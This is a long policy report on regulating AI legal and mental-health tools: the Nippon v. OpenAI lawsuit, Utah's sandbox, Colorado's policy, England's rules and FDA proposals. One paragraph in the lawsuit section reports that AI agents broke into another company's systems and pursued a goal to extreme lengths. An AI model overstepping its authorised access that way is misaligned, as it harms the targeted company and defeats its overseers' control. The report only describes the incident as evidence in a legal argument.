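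Kalish reports that the case was still pending on October 9, 2026. The February 2025 ruling against Dela Torre therefore remains the only judicial finding about the settlement, and no court has found that OpenAI did anything wrong. Even a decision on OpenAI's motion would not establish what happened, because at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. Nippon could defeat the motion and later fail to prove its case.

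### Can software practise law?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person. Cunningham made the same argument, and Player replied that there is a corporation behind the software. Player's reply fits an Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls this the obvious law to use, but Nippon relied on the older Attorney Act, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals. Even if OpenAI wins this case on the wording of the Attorney Act, another plaintiff could still try the 1917 law.

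OpenAI also says that ChatGPT only predicts which words should come next. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it also calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool" that gives more people access to justice. These positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, because a tool can be helpful without understanding the law, as a book of legal forms is.

But the argument fits badly with the reason for licensing lawyers. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court said that limits on who could represent litigants protected them from the ignorance and "unskillfulness of pretenders". If ChatGPT has no legal skill, its users need that protection more.

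After a group of AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" and willing to go to extreme lengths to reach a goal. Nippon argues that this description contradicts the picture of AI as a mere word predictor. It also cites research on behaviour that courts usually treat as signs of intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough to show intent and that the AI must have desired the result.

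Engineers often describe software this way without meaning that it has intentions, so the incident report is weak evidence. The dispute over intent also matters more to the contract claim than to the licensing claim, because the part of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes forbids practising without a licence and does not mention intent.

Another question is whether the user or the software did the legal work. If Dela Torre had copied a sample motion from a book, nobody would accuse the publisher of representing her. But Kalish thinks it would be a clear violation if an unlicensed friend had given her the same help as ChatGPT, because the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't cover those who help them. According to Nippon, ChatGPT acted more like the friend, because it assessed her lawyer's email, proposed arguments based on her situation and wrote the motion.

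If ChatGPT's help counts as practising law, OpenAI is the only realistic defendant besides Dela Torre, because a program has no money or licence to lose. The same Stanford series proposes product liability instead, which would make a company liable for a harmful design whether or not its software practised law. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* compares Nippon's case with a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million. It calls the legal setup identical, which goes too far because the jury found that the platforms had caused addiction and mental health harms, whereas Nippon wants compensation for help that ChatGPT gave to its opponent.

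Nippon is also an awkward plaintiff for a licensing claim, because licensing is meant to protect the client, and the client here, Dela Torre, has praised the product. Someone like Faridian, who paid for documents and says they were useless, is closer to the kind of person the law is meant to protect.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about what is at stake. Mixon (2026), managing attorney at a California appeals court, warns in *The practice nobody licensed* that if nobody is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession". Ferguson would worry less about the profession than about whether the advice is accurate and the advertising honest. That position serves customers better if they can find out how accurate a product is, but at present they usually have to rely on the seller for that information.

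### Who the licensing rules stop

So far, these rules have restrained people and small companies more than ChatGPT. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers in New York to help poor people fill in a one-page form when a creditor sued them. The volunteers may no longer give this guidance, Hickey reports, but New Yorkers can still ask ChatGPT about the same form. In 2022 a federal court stopped the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the volunteers, on free speech grounds. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025, holding that the lower court had applied too strict a test to the rules, and the lower court dismissed the case in March 2026. Upsolve plans to appeal.

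South Carolina's Supreme Court was more accommodating in 2024, when it gave the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, provisional permission to train volunteers to help tenants facing eviction. The permission lasts three years. Lawyers supervise the volunteers and periodically review their work, and the NAACP agreed to share data about what succeeds and what fails. The programme could therefore serve as a test of this kind of help, but no comparable agreement covers tenants who ask ChatGPT.

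Uncertainty about the law can also drive specialised companies away. Colin Rule runs the online dispute resolution company ODR.com. He told the panel Butler reported on that a state bar once sent him a letter about unauthorised practice, and he immediately left that market. Rule said he most wanted clarity from regulators. A small company may not be able to afford to fight even a weak lawsuit, while OpenAI can pay lawyers to contest Nippon's claims for years. If specialised services leave first, their customers may end up using a general chatbot not designed for legal problems, much as some former users of Ash turned to general chatbots for therapy.

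### New York's bill on chatbots

New York legislators have tried to avoid the question of whether software is a person by writing a rule specifically for chatbots. They were advancing a bill when Nippon sued that would stop AI chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to the legal news article *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Because licensed professionals include doctors as well as lawyers, the bill could cover both medical and legal advice.

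A private right to sue matters because state bars and attorneys general have limited staff, and a person who loses their home after bad advice has a strong reason to sue. But it would not help a company like Nippon, which was the user's opponent. Like the claim in Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, it also might not apply to a chatbot that states it is not a lawyer and then drafts a tenant's court response.

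### Evidence about accuracy

Neither dispute has shown how often consumer legal AI is right. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested its service, but did not show what share of its documents were wrong. Faridian's complaint described one customer's purchases, and customers who received good documents had no reason to sue.

Nippon's complaint mentions both ChatGPT's passing score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many states use to license lawyers, and a false citation it produced that ended up in a federal court filing. Neither fact helps much in predicting the tenant's chances. Bar exam questions supply the relevant facts, but a tenant may not mention the partial rent payment because they don't realise it matters. The filing with the false citation was made in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

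It is easier to measure how many people use AI in court than how well it serves them. Kalish cites two recent studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The studies relied on detecting AI-written text, so they would miss litigants who took ChatGPT's advice but wrote their own motions.

A useful test would start with real questions from tenants, including incomplete ones. Lawyers could grade answers from the chatbot and from other lawyers without knowing which were which, and penalize a missed filing deadline far more than a clumsy sentence. This would meet the kind of standard the FTC set for DoNotPay's advertising, but it would not show whether tenants do better in court. Researchers would also have to follow people who used the chatbot and compare them with similar people who had no help,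 as O'Leary proposed.

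## Utah, Colorado and England, where non-lawyers may give legal help

DoNotPay and OpenAI sold legal help without first seeking permission. Some authorities have decided in advance that people or companies without a law licence may do part of a lawyer's work. Utah set up a supervised scheme in 2020, Colorado announced in 2025 that it would not prosecute certain software companies, and England has long reserved only a short list of legal tasks for lawyers.

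### Paralegals with and without a lawyer

In most American states a paralegal may research a case, gather documents and draft papers, but only under a lawyer who takes responsibility for the work. A few states license paralegals to help clients directly in certain types of case. *Unlocking Legal Regulation*, a guide from IAALS, a Denver research institute that promotes such reforms, likens these licensed paralegals to nurse practitioners. An interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026) compares several states' programmes.

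| State | Documents | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | May draft their own | May represent clients, including in family and criminal cases |
| Colorado | May draft their own | May take part in hearings, after a recent expansion |
| Oregon | May draft their own | May attend and answer the judge's questions, but generally not examine witnesses |
| Minnesota | A supervising lawyer must co-sign court papers | May appear in certain family and housing cases |
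| Utah | Work mainly from approved forms | May sit with the client and answer the judge's factual questions |

Utah's licensed paralegals may handle divorce and other family matters, evictions and small debt cases, and may negotiate settlements. The state restricted them to using forms, partly to address lawyers' concerns. The online programme that supplied court forms has since closed, and the restriction now limits what they can do. The interim report describes the paralegal programme's growth as stagnant. In a survey of 26 Utah judges and court commissioners, 46% called these paralegals somewhat useful and only 7% called them very useful, while about a third had never met one in court.

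In England a paralegal needs no licence to advise the public, provided that they keep to work outside the reserved list.

A paralegal's licence belongs to a person who has trained and passed an exam, so it doesn't help a company that sells software. Utah's sandbox, however, was designed to authorise companies.

### How a company enters and leaves Utah's sandbox

Utah's sandbox lets companies offer otherwise forbidden legal services in return for reporting data. Standing Order 15, which took effect on August 14, 2020, authorizes it. The order, which the Utah Supreme Court (2025) later circulated to a reform committee, cites a study that put the unmet legal needs of low-income Utahns at 82%. The justices wrote that "we will never volunteer ourselves across the access-to-justice divide", meaning that free work by lawyers would never be enough. They planned a two-year pilot but later extended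 it to seven years, so under the revised order (Utah Supreme Court, 2022) it expires in August 2027.

A company applies to the court's Innovation Office, which judges whether the service would widen access without an unacceptable risk to consumers. The office makes a recommendation and the justices decide. A successful applicant may practise law in Utah, but only temporarily and only in the way the court has approved. The Utah Supreme Court's *Order for Authorization to Practice Law* (2020) for the company Firmly shows that the office weighed the risk to Firmly's customers against the risk they already faced.

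The office then places each company in one of three categories. It calls them levels of innovation, but they measure how much a lawyer is involved, because the court assumes that less involvement means more risk.

| Category | Who does the legal work | Extra safeguards since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Licensed lawyers or paralegals, in a business that non-lawyers partly or wholly own | None for competence, because professional rules already apply |
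| Moderate | Non-lawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer continuously involved | The lawyer oversees how the company develops the service and regularly checks its quality |
| High | Non-lawyers or software, with no regular involvement by a lawyer | The company must name one specific service, and two independent lawyers must assess it before launch |

Once a service is running, the company regularly reports what each client asked for, what they received, what they paid and how the matter ended. Analysts look for signs of harm, such as poor outcomes or services that differed from what clients wanted. Clients can complain to the office through a link on the company's website. The office may also pay Utah lawyers to audit a company's case files.

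The order also provides a way to exit the pilot. A company that keeps harm below a set threshold may receive a permanent licence, though the office still supervises it. This route remained unclear in practice, and Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, found that the uncertainty made companies hesitate to join. A start-up has little reason to build a service for one state if it doesn't know what will happen to the service when the pilot ends.

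### The complaint rate

Cornett and colleagues did their evaluation for IAALS, which has some stake in the result because it designed the model that Utah based the sandbox on. They published it in November 2025, but their counts stop at January 2024.

| Total by January 2024 | Number | Share of services |
|---|---|---|
| Services provided | 76,216 | – |
| Complaints | 14 | 1 in 5,444, or 0.018% |
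| Complaints linked to harm | 9 | 1 in 8,468, or 0.012% |

The evaluation gives the overall rate as one complaint per 4,011 services, which would require 19 complaints instead of 14. It also says complaints arose in "less than 0.01%" of services, which is too low for any of these counts.

Another reason to doubt the total of 14 complaints is that the court had already reported 14 in March 2023, when companies had provided a little over 40,000 services. If both figures are right, nobody complained about any of the next 36,000 or so services. Yet over the same ten months, the number of complaints linked to harm rose from seven to nine. The office may have reclassified two old complaints, or the total may be out of date.

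Even at 19, the rate would be very low. But it mainly describes lawyers who work for businesses with unusual owners, because lawyers or their employees provided about four-fifths of the services. Nobody can calculate a separate complaint rate for software from these figures, because the lawyer category includes software that fills in forms with a lawyer's involvement, while other software falls into the non-lawyer category.

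### Harm that clients cannot see

The sandbox recognises three kinds of harm: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a failure to use one's legal rights, and the purchase of an unnecessary or unsuitable service. A client without legal training will often miss all three, and won't complain, for example, that nobody raised a defence they never knew they had.

Whether a client finds out about a mistake depends on the service. A client who pays to have a criminal record cleared will probably learn whether it worked, but a business owner who pays for a contract review may not discover a missed clause until a dispute years later. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the sandbox's most common service in its early months, and people usually discover a mistake in a will after the client has died.

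If one service in 100 contained a serious mistake, there would have been about 760 such mistakes by January 2024, and the nine complaints linked to harm would represent roughly one in 85 of them. The true error rate could be far lower, but the complaint figures would look much the same either way. Complaints about veterinary X-ray software have the same weakness.

In March 2023 the justices acknowledged concerns that waiting for complaints was too passive, and decided that companies should send every client a short survey. It asks how likely the client is to recommend the service and how they benefited from it. The survey will reach more people, but a client who doesn't know about a mistake will still give a good rating.

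Audits are more informative about quality than the complaint count, because a lawyer who reads the file can see problems that the client can't. The office completed only three audits in the period that Cornett and colleagues studied, all of companies in the moderate category. The auditors found no substantial harm and judged the work at least satisfactory, but three audits are too few to support a general conclusion.

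Ordinary lawyers might not do better. No one systematically collects equivalent data on traditional legal services, so Utah has more data on its sandbox companies than on most of its law firms.

### Few AI companies, then a narrower scheme

The court had hoped to attract new technology. In January 2024 the scheme had 51 approved companies, 37 of them in the low category. An August 2026 draft report by a Utah Supreme Court working group (2026) lists only three participants with software-based services: 1Law, which handles injury claims and other matters, Superlegal, which reviews contracts, and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records. All three involved lawyers, and Rasa has since left.

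The court authorised one company in the high category, but it never launched its service and later withdrew. February's interim report said the court had approved no lawyer-free model, but the August draft corrects this and matches the evaluation's counts. The sandbox has therefore produced no evidence about legal software used without a lawyer, which is how people use ChatGPT.

Timing explains much of this. In 2020, legal software mostly assembled documents and managed workflows. The working group estimates that AI became able to handle complex legal tasks in 2025. By then, consumers were getting it directly from companies that had not sought Utah's approval. SixFifty, a legal software company, applied to the sandbox early but now operates entirely outside it, relying on disclaimers that its service is not legal advice. A company has little reason to accept audits and monthly reports if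 a disclaimer gives it enough protection.

From July 2023 the court required new applicants to show that they would reach people whom the market was failing to serve. In September 2024 the justices added that these people had to be in Utah, and applied the test to existing participants too. They wrote that companies in the low category, then three-quarters of the sandbox, were taking up a disproportionate amount of staff time. Some had used their authorisation as if it were the court's endorsement, and a sizeable group had no meaningful presence in the state. The court also stopped accepting for-profit immigration services and restarted the audits, which had lapsed.

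The narrowing made sense if the aim was to learn about new kinds of legal help, because a regulator learns little about software from a law firm with an outside investor. But companies in the low category had provided about 42% of the 76,216 services, and the court no longer wants most of those companies in the scheme. The complaint rate is therefore an imperfect guide to the companies that remain. The working group adds that the changing rules made investors less interested.

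Staffing was also a problem, because two employees and a volunteer committee supervised dozens of companies in many areas of law. A separate office in Utah's executive branch runs its own AI sandbox with five staff, including a machine learning expert, and supervises three companies. When one of the companies proposed a therapy app, the office consulted therapists before authorising it.

The working group now proposes to let technology companies provide legal services if they display warnings that the tool is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes, and that what users tell it is not confidential and could be used as evidence in court. The members were still discussing whether to also require a lawyer's involvement. Utah's scheme so far has collected data on very few AI products. If the court adopts the draft rule, the state will permit many such products but will not require companies to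 report any data.

### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

IAALS reports that Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's rules on practising law, adopted its non-prosecution policy in September 2025. A committee had first considered changing the definition of unauthorised practice. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the office's head, Jessica Yates, told Utah's working group that Colorado chose a three-year policy instead. The policy should therefore expire in September 2028.

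The policy covers certain providers that are not lawyers, particularly technology platforms. Yates has said it is meant for tools that help people who represent themselves, such as tenants in a dispute with a landlord, according to Berman, in *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The Utah draft summarises the conditions:

- a lawyer supervises the service or oversees its quality
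- the provider clearly discloses that it is not a licensed lawyer
- it is open about how it handles private information
- users acknowledge what the service is and what it can't do
- there is no evidence of misconduct, such as deceptive claims or harm to consumers

Yates added that a provider must take reasonable steps to reduce errors and must not act as the user's representative. The policy excludes matters involving imprisonment or juvenile detention, safety, or custody decisions.

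The requirement for a lawyer matters most. An established legal software company can hire one to check its templates and test its answers. The requirement is harder to meet for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can supervise its legal answers in advance without supervising much of the product. OpenAI could employ lawyers to test ChatGPT on common legal problems, but the policy's outline doesn't make clear how much checking would be enough.

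Colorado's approach resembles the FDA's enforcement discretion over wellness products. In a September 2026 letter, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel (2026) wrote that such companies "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law", and that it considers harm to consumers before deciding whether to prosecute. Minutes of the Utah Supreme Court (2025) working group describe the policy as "enforcement discretion, not authorization". The policy also binds only the office that made it, so it would not by itself stop a private company from suing, as Nippon did in Illinois.

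The conditions do not require companies to report how many people they serve, how often their answers are wrong or what happens to users' cases. The office can withdraw protection if it finds evidence of harm, but it would have to learn of the harm from complaints or someone else's research, and complaints have the same weakness as in Utah. When the policy expires in 2028, Colorado may know that few people complained but not whether the tools worked. It could cheaply learn more by asking each protected company for an annual sample of anonymised answers for lawyers to grade.

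An advantage of Colorado's policy over Utah's sandbox is that companies can use it without waiting for a two-person office to study their application. Some of Utah's applicants waited a long time for a decision. A small company that wants to help tenants may care more about a quick and clear answer than about a formal authorisation, and Colorado's policy comes close to giving it that answer.

### England's short list

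American states generally define legal practice broadly and then make exceptions. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 instead reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work, which according to the Utah draft includes giving legal advice.

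If the tenant who asked a chatbot about a partial rent payment lived in England, the chatbot could apply the law to the tenant's facts and recommend what to do, and its maker would not need a licence. The distinction between information and advice, which causes so much trouble in America, hardly matters there. But if the company also ran the court case for the tenant, it would probably be conducting litigation, which is on the list.

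Garfield does both reserved and unreserved legal work. It uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims track of the English courts, which generally handles claims of up to £10,000. Sending a reminder to a late payer and advising on whether a claim is worth bringing are unreserved, but starting and running the claim for a client is reserved. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most English law firms, authorised Garfield in May 2025 and called it the first firm to provide legal services through AI.

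The SRA wanted to know how Garfield would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The client must approve each step before the system takes it. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases, as the false citation in Dela Torre's filing showed. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the insurance the SRA requires of law firms.

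These conditions suit Garfield's work better than they would suit most legal problems. Small debt claims are repetitive and usually depend on an invoice, a contract and a date, so the ban on citing cases matters little. A firm that handled employment disputes would struggle under the same ban.

Garfield could have stayed outside regulation by selling letters, advice and draft documents and leaving each client to file the claim, but it had several reasons to seek authorisation. An authorised firm can itself take the claim through court, which is what a busy shopkeeper is paying for. Clients of a solicitors' firm can complain to an ombudsman and claim on the firm's insurance, and their communications with its lawyers can be legally privileged, so an opponent can't normally demand to see them. A debtor may also take a law firm's letter more seriously than one from a software company. A firm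 that agrees its methods with the regulator beforehand is also less likely to face a dispute later about whether it broke the rules.

England therefore gives companies a choice that DoNotPay never had. They can do unreserved work freely, or accept strict rules in return for the right to do more. Some will choose the strict rules for their commercial benefits. Customers of the unregulated companies are worse off because they have no ombudsman and perhaps no insurance to protect them, and they may not realise this.

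### Mazur and the limits on unqualified staff

It is less clear who inside an authorised firm may do the reserved work. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a dispute over unpaid legal fees, the defendants objected that an employee without a practising certificate had run the case against them. In September 2025 the High Court held that working for an authorised firm does not entitle such an employee to conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision, though they may support a solicitor who conducts it.

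This alarmed many firms, especially those that handle many debt and injury claims, because they had long relied on experienced staff who were not solicitors. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members include many such staff, appealed, so the 2025 ruling may not be the final statement of the law.

The argument matters for AI even though the employee in *Mazur* was a person. If supervision isn't enough to let an unqualified employee run a case, it probably isn't enough for software either. Garfield's solicitors would then have to make the important decisions in each claim, which would raise the firm's costs. If a solicitor may delegate the work while keeping responsibility for it, Garfield's arrangement is easier to defend, since the SRA already holds named solicitors accountable. Either way, a firm whose solicitor is responsible in name only for an automated process would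 be in a weak position.

### Better than a lawyer, or better than nothing?

Utah's sandbox also changed the standard for judging a legal service. Standing Order 15 directs the Innovation Office to measure risk against the options people actually have, not against "an ideal of perfect legal representation by a lawyer". In many cases, according to the order, people have no help at all. Butler reports a description of this standard by Nathanael Player, who was vice chair of the committee that helped apply it.

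In an invented example of how the standard works, 100 tenants each have a good defence to eviction. Without help, 20 raise it in time. With a chatbot, 60 do, but five of the original 20 now fail because the chatbot gave them the wrong deadline. With a lawyer, 90 would have succeeded.

| | Raise the defence in time |
|---|---|
| No help | 20 |
| Chatbot | 60 (15 who would have managed alone, 45 who would not) |
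| Lawyer | 90 |

With the chatbot, 30 tenants do worse than they would with a lawyer, but a net 40 do better than they would with no help. Utah's standard would favour allowing it, which seems right if none of these tenants could get a lawyer.

Critics can object that an average gain doesn't compensate the five tenants who lost a case they would have won alone, and who may never learn what went wrong. Bad help can leave someone worse off than no help, by persuading them to reject a fair settlement or to keep filing hopeless motions, as Nippon says happened to Dela Torre. It may also be unfair for regulators to accept a lower standard for people who can't pay, because those people may be stuck with it and the pressure to fund legal aid may weaken.

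Supporters reply that refusing the chatbot also harms people, in this case the 45 tenants who would have lost without it. They are harder to identify because nobody files a complaint about a service that was never offered. Sonja Ebron, who runs the legal software company Courtroom5, says in IAALS's *Regulating AI in Legal Services* that for people who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a well-designed tool is often "no help at all". Ebron sells such a tool, but Utah's figure for unmet legal needs supports her point. The order also requires the office to set limits on harm that reflect its likelihood and severity, so a tool that occasionally led to someone losing their home could exceed those limits even if it usually saved people money.

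The reply doesn't apply to every customer, though. Small businesses received 40% of the services that Utah's sandbox had delivered by March 2023, and some of them could presumably have paid an ordinary lawyer.

A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can now ask ChatGPT for free, which wasn't possible in 2020. A company that charges for a legal tool should therefore have to show that the tool is better than a general-purpose chatbot, which is a harder test than showing it is better than no help. The wording of Utah's order already allows for this test because it refers to current options, which now include chatbots.

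Utah has little evidence on whether its sandbox meets its own standard. In March 2023, two and a half years after the launch, the justices wrote that they had "very little data" on whether consumers were benefiting. The office could count complaints about the services it had approved but couldn't show that those services were better than no help at all.

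## Ways to draw the boundary, and their costs

Utah's court wanted to know whether new legal services helped people, but in its sandbox it mostly counted complaints. A company can avoid the FDA's device rules by describing its product differently, and a licensing board can hold a vet responsible for software that nobody outside the company that makes it has tested. Five designs for better rules address these problems, but each has its own drawbacks.

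An invented product helps to compare them. A small American company has an app that talks with adults about low mood and suggests exercises. The app runs on another company's language model, and the small company calls it a wellness product. Outside states such as Illinois and Nevada, the company could probably launch it without showing anyone test results.

### Rules based on function and risk

A regulator could judge a product by what it does and how much harm a mistake would cause, rather than by its label. Companies then couldn't change their obligations by rewording a website. Data & Society urged the FDA to treat mental health chatbots this way, and the FDA explored a related idea in an August 18, 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

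The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales, one of which measures how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes four steps on this scale. The table applies them to the low-mood app.

| How independently the software acts | What the low-mood app might do |
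|---|---|
| Gives information | Explain that poor sleep can worsen low mood |
| Directs the user to act | Tell a user to phone a crisis line tonight |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Change a user's treatment plan once a clinician approves |
| Acts alone | Change the plan by itself |

The other scale measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong answer. In the FDA's examples, software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, though both only give advice. Among software that acts by itself, a program that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection rates lower than one that starts emergency stroke treatment.

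A disclaimer would not help a company much. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that an answer can direct someone's actions without using words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The agency would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop. For example, a user might ask the low-mood app about sleep and, twenty messages later, whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Sending every unhappy user to hospital would also be a bad approach, because unnecessary alarms cause anxiety and waste medical care.

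The higher a function rated, the more evidence the FDA might want. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares this approach to how doctors are evaluated. The maker would test the finished product on tasks such as recognising a crisis, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow" deployment, in which staff record the software's answers but don't use them in patients' care. Shadow deployment suits X-ray software better than the low-mood app, because what a user types next depends on the app's last reply. The company would learn more from trained actors playing patients, another of the FDA's options.

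However, a product's label still matters under the two scales, because they apply only to software that already counts as a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not explain which generative AI functions count. If the low-mood app qualifies as a wellness product, the FDA would not rate it. To change that, the agency would have to consider function and risk when it decides what is a device, and the statute's focus on intended use limits how far it can do so. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it changes no policy, and formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance took years to follow.

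The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely different advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence a product needs but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class or its route to market. It warns that if a slightly higher rating brings much heavier requirements, manufacturers may "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". WHOOP's changes to its blood pressure dial suggest that this worry is realistic.

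The Chamber also asks for clear, objective criteria, which would themselves create boundaries. The FDA could reduce the problem by raising its evidence requirements in small steps, so that a company saves little by staying just below a boundary.

The FDA and the Chamber also disagree about software for patients. The FDA suggests that it may be riskier than software for clinicians because patients often can't check the answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens next, since preparing someone for an appointment is very different from recommending an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help the low-mood app, whose users may have no appointment coming up. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI.

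### The same basic duties for everyone

Lawmakers could instead leave the boundary where it is and give companies on both sides a few duties, such as publishing test results and reporting serious incidents. This would address the lack of evidence in lightly regulated fields. Brundage proposed one such duty, disclosure labels for veterinary AI.

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants something similar for medical devices. It recommends that anyone should be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any harmful incidents, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also wants companies to monitor their devices throughout their working lives, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance,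 innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 people and organisations that answered the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules are sufficient. But the commission's proposed duties wouldn't apply to a wellbeing app that isn't a medical device unless the government extended them.

North Carolina already imposes a few duties on websites that fill in legal documents from a customer's answers. These grew out of a dispute between the state bar and LegalZoom, according to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a white paper from the National Center for State Courts. A company must register every year, paying at most $100 at first and $50 after that, and the state bar cannot refuse to register it. The company must also have a local lawyer review every blank template and must run a complaints process.

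A small company can afford this, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish how well the documents work. The template check also wouldn't suit a chatbot, which writes each answer from scratch.

Device companies object that such duties would duplicate existing ones. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, while manufacturers asked the agency to use its existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the industry's argument that the FDA's quality-management rules are sufficient. That may be true for devices the FDA has cleared, but the agency doesn't enforce those rules against wellness products, so the new duties wouldn't duplicate existing ones for the maker of the low-mood app.

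It is harder to stop companies from choosing tests that make their products look good. A common test would help, and Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks that would let reviewers compare products. A duty that applied to every company would also be fairer to those like Slingshot, which gave its critics evidence by publishing a study.

Like complaints, incident reports can miss harm, because a user who gets worse may not blame the app. Independent clinicians could read a sample of conversations instead, but the sample would have to be large. Ash's software flagged a possible crisis in about one session in 100. At that rate, 1,000 random sessions would contain about ten crises, too few to distinguish reliably between an app that misses 5% of them and one that misses 20%. Reviewers would learn more by also choosing sessions that mention warning signs such as hopelessness.

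### Permission that depends on reporting

Under conditional entry, a company may offer its product before it has full proof, but it must report data and can lose permission if it doesn't. This addresses Woebot's problem of having to pay for authorisation before earning anything from the product. It would also produce better evidence than an exemption would.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot comes close to this design. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may offer an unauthorised device for care under ACCESS, a payment scheme in Medicare (the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people). The FDA considers the device's safety data and whether patients could reasonably expect to benefit. The company proposes performance goals, regular reports (every six months, for example) and a date for seeking authorisation. The FDA expects every participant to apply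 for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot. It plans to accept up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has chosen four companies so far for its digital device pilot, two of them in mental health. SonderMind offers an app for people who are also in therapy or taking medication. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides CBT through phone calls with an AI voice agent, which a clinician oversees. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* identifies Limbic's product as one of two in the pilot that use generative AI.

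Limbic has more published evidence than most such companies. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* reports seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents. But the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work for the uses in the pilot.

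Patients in such a scheme are therefore helping to test an unproven product. A participating company can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, though the agency decides case by case. In the August paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics argues that it should, because a study before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics' clients would save money under this arrangement. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* warns that the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out its monitoring ideas.

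Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has reached patients. That may be acceptable for a poor sleep tip, but it isn't for a missed suicidal crisis. TEMPO therefore excludes devices that could pose a serious risk and requires a clinician's supervision. SonderMind's app, for instance, is not for people who are suicidal or psychotic.

The FDA hasn't published a rule on when a participant would lose its place in the pilot. The pilot rests on enforcement discretion, so the agency could presumably withdraw its promise not to enforce. Utah's rules are clearer, because the court can suspend or end a company's authorisation on evidence of harm to consumers, as NCSC explains. A stronger scheme would also end permission automatically when a report is seriously late. But patients could then lose a service they rely on, as Ash's British users did. Limiting the number of patients would make it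 easier for a regulator to act, and patients who already have a clinician would still have that support.

Companies also need a reason to join, and conditional entry works poorly when they have an easier way into the market. In Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), lawyers complained that the FDA had given little concrete detail about the benefits. By joining, Limbic could reach some of Medicare's 34 million beneficiaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The maker of the low-mood app has less reason to apply, because it can already sell to the public as a wellness company without reporting anything. SixFifty similarly stayed outside Utah's sandbox.

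The FDA's promise doesn't bind the states either. Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so Limbic could have trouble offering its service there.

Britain may adopt a broader version. The commission recommends staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. New AI models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once shown to perform safely. The government and the MHRA would still have to turn this into working rules.

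The MHRA's existing sandbox, the AI Airlock, can help the agency decide what evidence to ask for. It has a more limited purpose than staged authorisation, which would let companies collect that evidence from patients.

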